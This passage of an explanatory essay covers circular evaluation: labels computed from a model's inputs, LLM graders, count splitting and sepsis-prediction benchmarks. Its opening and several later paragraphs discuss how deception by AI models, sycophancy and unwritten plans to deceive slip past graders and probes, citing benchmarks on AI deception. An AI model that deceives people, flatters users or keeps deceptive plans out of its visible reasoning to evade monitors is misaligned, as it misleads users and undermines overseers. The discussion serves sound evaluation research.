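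Intentions are much harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a grader that calls a transcript deceptive only when the model has written its plan to deceive in its reasoning. Such a grader would label every transcript with an unwritten plan "honest", so a probe that detects only talk about deception could score 100%. Smith and colleagues also doubt that a model is deceiving anyone when it plays a lying character in an obviously fictional scene. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that developers have presented some probes as deception detectors although the training data effectively taught them to detect lies.

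Some projects keep training labels separate from test labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), a classifier of harmful text, used GPT-4.1 to add training labels for the type of harm and the type of attack, but its main test benchmarks don't use those labels, so a classifier wouldn't automatically get credit for copying GPT-4.1's mistakes. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts independently relabelled each of 600 scenarios from a deception benchmark whose original labels came from a language model.

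### The case for model graders

A language model can label texts almost instantly and far more cheaply than people can, so researchers can test more systems on more material. Dietz and colleagues note that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to judge relevance for its search engine, Bing. Sometimes the realistic alternative is no test, which is the reason *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives for its own benchmark of code quality. Human scores cover 15 of the benchmark's 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of the benchmark measures agreement with that model.

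Graders also agree with people fairly well on many tasks. Agreement is often measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of whether chatbots admit to being AI, kappa was 0.895 between the grader and human labels on 305 responses, and 0.906 between two people. The grader also gave no systematic advantage to a model from its own company. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception in simulated social situations, kappa was 0.709 between the grader and human labels, and 0.792 between people.

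*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, compared three candidate graders with human labels on 100 responses and chose the best, which agreed on 94%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the same responses were used to choose and measure the grader. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) partly avoids this problem. It required each candidate grader to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, with no more than 15% of its "lie" labels wrong, on both a development set and 30 further items that people labelled after the grader's instructions were final.

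High agreement between a grader and people limits how much shared errors can distort a score. By the bound given earlier, if the grader agrees with people on 94% of the test items, a model's accuracy on the human labels is within 6 points of the score the grader gives it. Two models whose scores are less than 12 points apart could still be ranked in the wrong order.

An average agreement rate can also hide errors that all go in the same direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares a grader with a human majority on 299 answers that might show sycophancy, meaning inappropriate agreement with the user. The grader flagged all 131 answers that the people had flagged, plus 24 others. Overall agreement was 92%, but the grader's definition was broader. A classifier that learned this definition perfectly would score 100% against the grader and 92% against the people.

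A grader must be more accurate when the trait is rare. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra had seven deceptive transcripts among the 405 with a clear verdict. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of honest transcripts as deceptive, it would produce about eight false positives.

Agreement between graders can't replace these comparisons with people. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between its two strongest independent graders, but warns that this doesn't measure accuracy. The people also need to work without seeing the grader's answers. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer first tended to adopt it, even when it was wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) also recognises that labelling without seeing the scores is a safe way to prevent this, though the experts then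 get no help.

Using a grader from another company can reduce preference for a familiar style. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) cites its use of two model families, Claude and Llama, as a defence against circularity. Kim and colleagues' results suggest this defence is only partial, because accurate models from different companies still share many errors.

The evidence therefore supports using a model grader mainly on the kinds of text and systems for which someone has compared it with human graders. *LLJ Cards* (2026) likewise treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score in a given context, not of the grader itself. Umbrela ranked the original search systems much as people did, but that result was not a good guide to how well it would agree with people on systems that contained Umbrela.

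### A different loop with the same name

Some authors use "circularity" for a slower process that affects a whole field. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks gradually come to define the abilities they were meant to measure. Researchers choose a test for some ability, developers build systems that do well on it, and people come to equate the ability with success on the test. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from test data leaking into training, and also from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, because Goodhart's law assumes that the real target stays the same.

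Kalaitzidis's main example is a proposal for machines that learn autonomously from their surroundings. One proposed measure is the number of attempts a system needs to reach a set standard. He objects that a system could do well on this measure without the feedback between action and environment that such learning requires. Better labels wouldn't solve this problem, because a test could measure the wrong ability even if people who had never seen the system's output labeled every item correctly.

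## Ways to make the labels independent of the inputs

The office software defines its labels in terms of the model's inputs, so the labels also contain the chance errors in each hour's readings. Computing the labels from a second set of sensors would remove the shared errors, but the labels would still miss the solvent fumes. To detect the fumes, somebody has to observe the air, or the people breathing it, in some other way. Cheaper remedies usually remove either the shared errors or the shared definition, but not both.

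### Removing the defining features

Hagmann and Riezler recommend keeping the measurements that define a label out of the model's inputs. An analyst who knows the office rule only has to delete the carbon dioxide and dust columns. The model can then no longer apply the rule directly, but it may be able to estimate the deleted values from the remaining columns.

A model can sometimes reconstruct a deleted input exactly from the remaining ones. Creatinine helps define the kidney score, and the inputs in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* include the ratio of blood urea nitrogen to creatinine. A flexible model that receives both this ratio and blood urea nitrogen can recover creatinine by division, so deleting the creatinine column does very little to make the labels independent of the inputs.

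More often the stand-ins are imperfect, but a model can average several of them so that their errors partly cancel. Suppose each stand-in has a correlation of 0.8 with the deleted statistic, their errors are independent, and everything is normally distributed. If the label splits the rows at the statistic's average, Sheppard's formula gives an accuracy of 79.5% with one stand-in, 88.6% with four and 92.6% with ten.

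A high score after the deletion doesn't always mean the test is still circular. If the stand-ins are altered copies of the deleted readings, like the 20 extra columns in Neji and colleagues' first release, they contain the same chance errors and the test is about as circular as before. If they are separate measurements, the score shows how well they can replace the official ones. In both cases, the score doesn't measure how often the rule is right.

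Accuracy may also fall to the level of a constant guess, as it did for the liver score without bilirubin, even if the remaining inputs contain useful information. Suppose 24% of patients have a raised liver score, and a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups with risks of 16% and 32%. A normal score is more likely in both groups, so the most accurate model calls every patient normal and is right 76% of the time. Ranking the patients by risk, however, gives an AUC of 0.61, against 0.5 for a constant guess. An analyst who removes defining features should therefore report a ranking measure as well as accuracy.

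Deleting columns also changes the model under test. Bilirubin is an important sign of liver trouble, so any hospital would want a model that includes it. A test without bilirubin therefore measures the performance of a weaker model than the one the hospital would use.

### Splitting the data behind the label

If the label comes from repeated measurements, the analyst can keep every column and divide the measurements instead. Suppose the warehouse inspector tries each machine 18 times. The model receives the number of starts in nine randomly chosen trials, and the label is "reliable" if the machine started at least five times in the other nine. The model now matches the label 82.8% of the time, the same rate as with fresh trials. The expert who knows every p matches it 87.7% of the time, so she correctly ranks above the model.

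This method leaves the model with only half of the data. A model that received all 18 results would be right about the construct 90.7% of the time (tossing a coin when a machine starts exactly nine times), compared with 87.7% for a model that receives nine. The analyst can go back to using all 18 after the test, in which case the test score slightly understates the model's accuracy. Readers also need to know that the best possible score is 87.7%, or they may mistake 82.8% for a poor result.

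Neuroscientists call this mistake "double dipping", a term popularized by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). A brain scan measures activity in many thousands of small volumes called voxels. A researcher who double dips might pick the voxels that responded most strongly to faces, then use the same scans to report how strongly those voxels respond to faces. If 1,000 voxels contain only noise, the strongest one will average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero in the scans used to pick it, but zero in new scans. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers they checked. Their remedy is to select the voxels with one part of the data and measure the response with another.

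Often there is only one measurement, but if it is a count, it can be split at random. Neufeld, Gao, Witten and colleagues introduced this as "count splitting" in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022). In these studies, biologists count the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell, use the counts to sort the cells into groups, and then test which genes differ between the groups. Because the group labels come from the same counts, the test can find differences even among identical cells.

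The office's dust sensor can serve as an example. Suppose it counts particles in a small sample of air, every room is equally dusty, and the average count is ten. If the software writes "dusty" whenever the count exceeds ten, the count predicts the label perfectly, although the label records nothing but luck. To split a count, the analyst tosses a fair coin for each particle and assigns it to the input on heads and to the label on tails. A count of 12 might become 7 and 5. If the total follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual distribution for independent random events, the chance of getting a particles in the input and b in the label is

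P(a, b) = e^(−λ) · λ^(a+b)/(a+b)! · (a+b)!/(a!·b!) · (1/2)^(a+b)

= [e^(−λ/2) · (λ/2)^a/a!] · [e^(−λ/2) · (λ/2)^b/b!]

The second line is the product of two Poisson probabilities, each with mean λ/2, so the two parts, *a* and *b*, are independent. If the new label is "dusty" when *b* exceeds five, 38.4% of the samples are dusty, and no model can beat the 61.6% accuracy of always answering "not dusty". If some rooms really were dustier than others, *a* would help to predict *b*, but only because of those differences.

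*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi, Gao and Witten, 2024) extends the idea to other distributions. If a reading's error is normally distributed with a known variance, the analyst can draw a random number from the same distribution, add it to the reading to get the input, and subtract it from the reading to get the value used to compute the label. The errors of these two values are independent, though each has twice the original variance. If the analyst takes the variance from the sensor's manual and that figure is too low, the two errors are still correlated.

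Splitting doesn't remove an error that affects both parts. If the sensor's pump draws 30% too much air, both half-counts will be 30% too high on average. Or suppose the warehouse inspector uses a booster battery, so that every machine with p above 0.4 starts more often than not. With thousands of trials in each half, the model would match the label almost every time, but the label would be wrong for the tenth of the machines with p between 0.4 and 0.5.

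### Forecasting a later label

Researchers who predict sepsis can reasonably answer the charge of circularity, because some of the measurements behind the label don't exist yet when the model makes its forecast. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes a strict test in which researchers excluded children who already met the sepsis criteria in their first four hours of emergency care, and predicted which of the others would meet them, or develop septic shock, within the next 48 hours. The AUC exceeded 0.92 on patients from a later period than the training data.

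But slowly changing or carried-forward measurements can bring part of the labeling rule back into the inputs, as Hagmann and colleagues warn. Excluding patients who already meet the criteria doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose the office's limit for carbon dioxide is one standard deviation above the average, and each hourly reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the next. A room a tenth of a standard deviation below the limit has a 33% chance of exceeding it an hour later, compared with 1% for an average room. A model can therefore rank the rooms well by their distance from the limit, without any information about whether the limit is in the right place.

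The sepsis formula also uses past measurements. Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022) applied Sepsis-3 to their records in *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, taking the worst score for each organ in the previous 24 hours, as the scoring system prescribes. An organ-failure score for four hours from now therefore covers 20 hours of data that could already be among a model's inputs. Only a forecast at least 24 hours ahead avoids this overlap.

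Because the Sepsis-3 label also depends on orders for antibiotics and cultures, a model can appear to forecast sepsis by detecting that doctors have begun to treat it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use. In 84.8% of the hospital stays with sepsis, an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test came before the patient met the criteria. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

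| Predictions that count towards the AUC | Version 1 (Kamran and colleagues) | Version 2 (Wong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | – |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 0.80–0.90 |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different sepsis formulas and patients. In Wong and colleagues' data, version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the criteria.

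In the earlier study, version 1 did no better than guessing once the doctors' actions were excluded. Part of the drop may be due to having less information about a patient early in a stay. Version 2 lost only about two points, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on doctors having already acted. However, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged went on to meet the criteria.

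Version 2 was also sending alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help create the label, so the alerts could be causing some of the labels that the model predicts. Wong and colleagues report that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after hospitals switched to version 2. This is evidence against a large effect, although the same hospitals had already been getting alerts from version 1.

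A model that predicts sepsis onset, as defined by the Sepsis-3 formula, may still warn clinicians too late, even if it does so hours ahead. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A warning four hours before onset would therefore have come three hours after they wanted to begin treatment.

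Hagmann and colleagues suggest forecasting the measurements and then applying the definition to the forecasts. The researcher can then compare the bilirubin forecast with the assumption that bilirubin won't change, and learning a table of cut-offs doesn't raise the model's score. This method doesn't test the definition itself.

### Sepsis labels from doctors

Labels in this field are still usually computed with formulas. The review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* found that 32 of 34 studies used Sepsis-3 and the other two used Sepsis-2. The main alternative is the Mannheim hospital's daily questionnaire for intensive-care doctors, described earlier.

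In a check on 127 patients, pairs of doctors agreed almost perfectly on whether a patient had sepsis, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). According to *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge*, the doctors' labels agreed much less with Sepsis-3 (kappa 0.34). Lindner and colleagues analysed 7,291 questionnaires and found that the Sepsis-3 and older formulas detected about 70% of what the doctors called sepsis and correctly ruled it out in 92% of the rest. For the onset of sepsis, the figures were about 55% and 83%. If the doctors are right, a model that reproduced Sepsis-3 perfectly would miss about three in ten cases.

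The doctors may not always be right. Only three of them took part in the agreement check, and they worked in the same unit, so they could share habits. Their agreement on whether a patient had a suspected infection was only slight, which is odd because sepsis is by definition a response to infection. The earlier paper says the doctors were told to use their own judgement and not follow the guidelines strictly, but Lindner and colleagues say they had no instructions.

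Models can learn these labels moderately well. In the earlier paper, with 620 patients, the best model had an AUC of 0.84 four hours before onset and 0.67 at 24 hours. *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* used 1,275 patients and a different kind of network. A single network had an AUC of 0.71 at four hours, and combining networks trained on individual patients raised this to 0.78. The combination gave more weight to networks that had correctly predicted the doctors' earlier labels for the same patient, so the labelling process supplied part of the input. With equal weights, the AUC was 0.76.

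The forecasts may also give less warning than they appear to. Early in the survey, each label covered 24 hours, and the researchers placed the onset in the middle. If the real onset was equally likely at any time in that window, a prediction made four hours before the labeled onset came after the real one in a third of cases. Later labels used six-hour windows, which are short enough to avoid this.

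A linear model in the earlier paper assigned higher risk to patients with more platelets and less creatinine, the reverse of the official organ-failure score. This suggests that the model wasn't reproducing the score's formula. The weights are harder to interpret medically because the model also received the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine, and overlapping inputs can make individual weights misleading.

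### Other instruments and later outcomes

*Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge* compares the problem to testing the law of the lever on a seesaw. The test requires the riders' weights, but weighing them on a beam balance assumes the law being tested. A spring scale avoids this because it works on a different principle. In the office, a laboratory analysis of an air sample could provide independent labels, as could a questionnaire for the people in the room, provided they haven't seen the readings.

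Computing the labels with a second formula doesn't provide the same independence. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that one model had an AUC of 0.84 for predicting whether patients would meet Sepsis-3 within eight hours, and 0.86 for SEP-1, a definition used to monitor the quality of American hospitals. But both definitions depend on signs of organ failure, so a model that has learned those signs will do well on both.

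A later outcome, such as death, is less prone to circularity because nobody can compute it from today's blood results. But it may not measure the condition the model is meant to detect. In Lindner and colleagues' data, 19.5% of patients whose worst diagnosis was SIRS (a body-wide inflammatory reaction, here without sepsis) died in intensive care, compared with 5.9% of those whose worst diagnosis was sepsis. A good sepsis detector could therefore do badly if researchers scored it against deaths. Treatment also changes outcomes. Caruana and colleagues (2015) found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, apparently because hospitals treated them more intensively.

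If independent labels are too expensive for the whole test set, a random sample is enough. Suppose an independent laboratory checks 400 rows and finds the software's label right in 80% of them, with a margin of error of about four points. By the earlier bound, a model that matches the label 99% of the time has an accuracy within one point of the label's, so the same 400 checks can be used to estimate the accuracy of every model on the leaderboard that matches the labels almost perfectly.

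The rows on which the model and the label disagree are worth checking separately. In a test set of 10,000 rows, a score of 99% leaves 100 of them. If the model is right on 60 and the label on 40, the model is 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the rule it learned from. Checking these rows can't replace checking the random sample, because it misses errors that the model and the label share. The checkers shouldn't see the label or the model's answer, and they need evidence that is still available. For example, a new reader can examine old X-rays, but nobody can now take an air sample from last March.

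### What to report

Most of this is easier if the authors disclose the labelling rule. *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) presents a documentation template for medical datasets and reports the problems that 21 experts described in choosing and using data. Labelling was among their main concerns, and one said that "understanding how the labels are generated is often the most difficult aspect". The template extends an earlier one that had 574 citations by then, but very few of the citing papers had filled it in. Several experts attributed this to a lack of credit for the work.

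Current guidelines do not always address overlap between the predictors and the outcome's definition. Under TRIPOD+AI (2024), the reporting guideline for prediction models that Wong and colleagues followed, authors should define the outcome and how they assessed it, define the predictors, and report any blinding of the people who assessed the outcome. Its checklist has no separate item for predictors that are also part of the outcome's definition. A sepsis study could comply by naming Sepsis-3 in one paragraph and listing bilirubin in a table, leaving the reader to notice the overlap. STARD (2015), for studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes an item on whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the result of the test. PROBAST (2019) includes a question on whether the predictors were excluded from the outcome definition, but it is a tool for reviewers to judge the risk of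 bias in studies that are already published.

Two baselines help to show the overlap. One is a constant guess, like the one Neji and colleagues report for their attack labels. The other is the labelling rule itself, run on the same inputs as the model. In the office example, the rule takes two lines of code and scores 100%, so a model that scores 99% does slightly worse. For a forecast, the second baseline applies the rule to the latest measurements and assumes that nothing changes. Authors should also report results with and without the features that define the labels, since the difference shows how much the model relies on them.

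### What to do with a score of 99%

A reader with access to the data can work through these steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. Find out who or what produced the labels, and write down the rule if there is one. If nobody knows, fit the additive models described earlier and score the columns one at a time and together.
2. Mark every input that the rule uses, along with any copies, ratios or totals from which a model could recover it.
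3. Score a constant guess and the bare rule on the same test rows. If the purpose is only to reproduce the rule, ordinary code may be enough.
4. Look for duplicates and near neighbours. Keep all rows from one patient, room or machine on the same side of the split, and test on a later period if the model is meant for future data.
5. Retrain without the marked inputs, and compare the result with the constant guess on a ranking measure as well as on accuracy.
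6. If the label comes from repeated measurements or counts, split them between the input and the label. For a forecast, count only predictions made before anybody acted on the suspected condition.
7. Get independent labels for a random sample, from people or instruments that don't use the model's inputs. Check the rows where the model and the old label disagree as well.
8. If step 7 is impossible, describe the score as agreement with the named rule or labeller, for example "agreement with Sepsis-3", and don't call it accuracy in detecting the condition.
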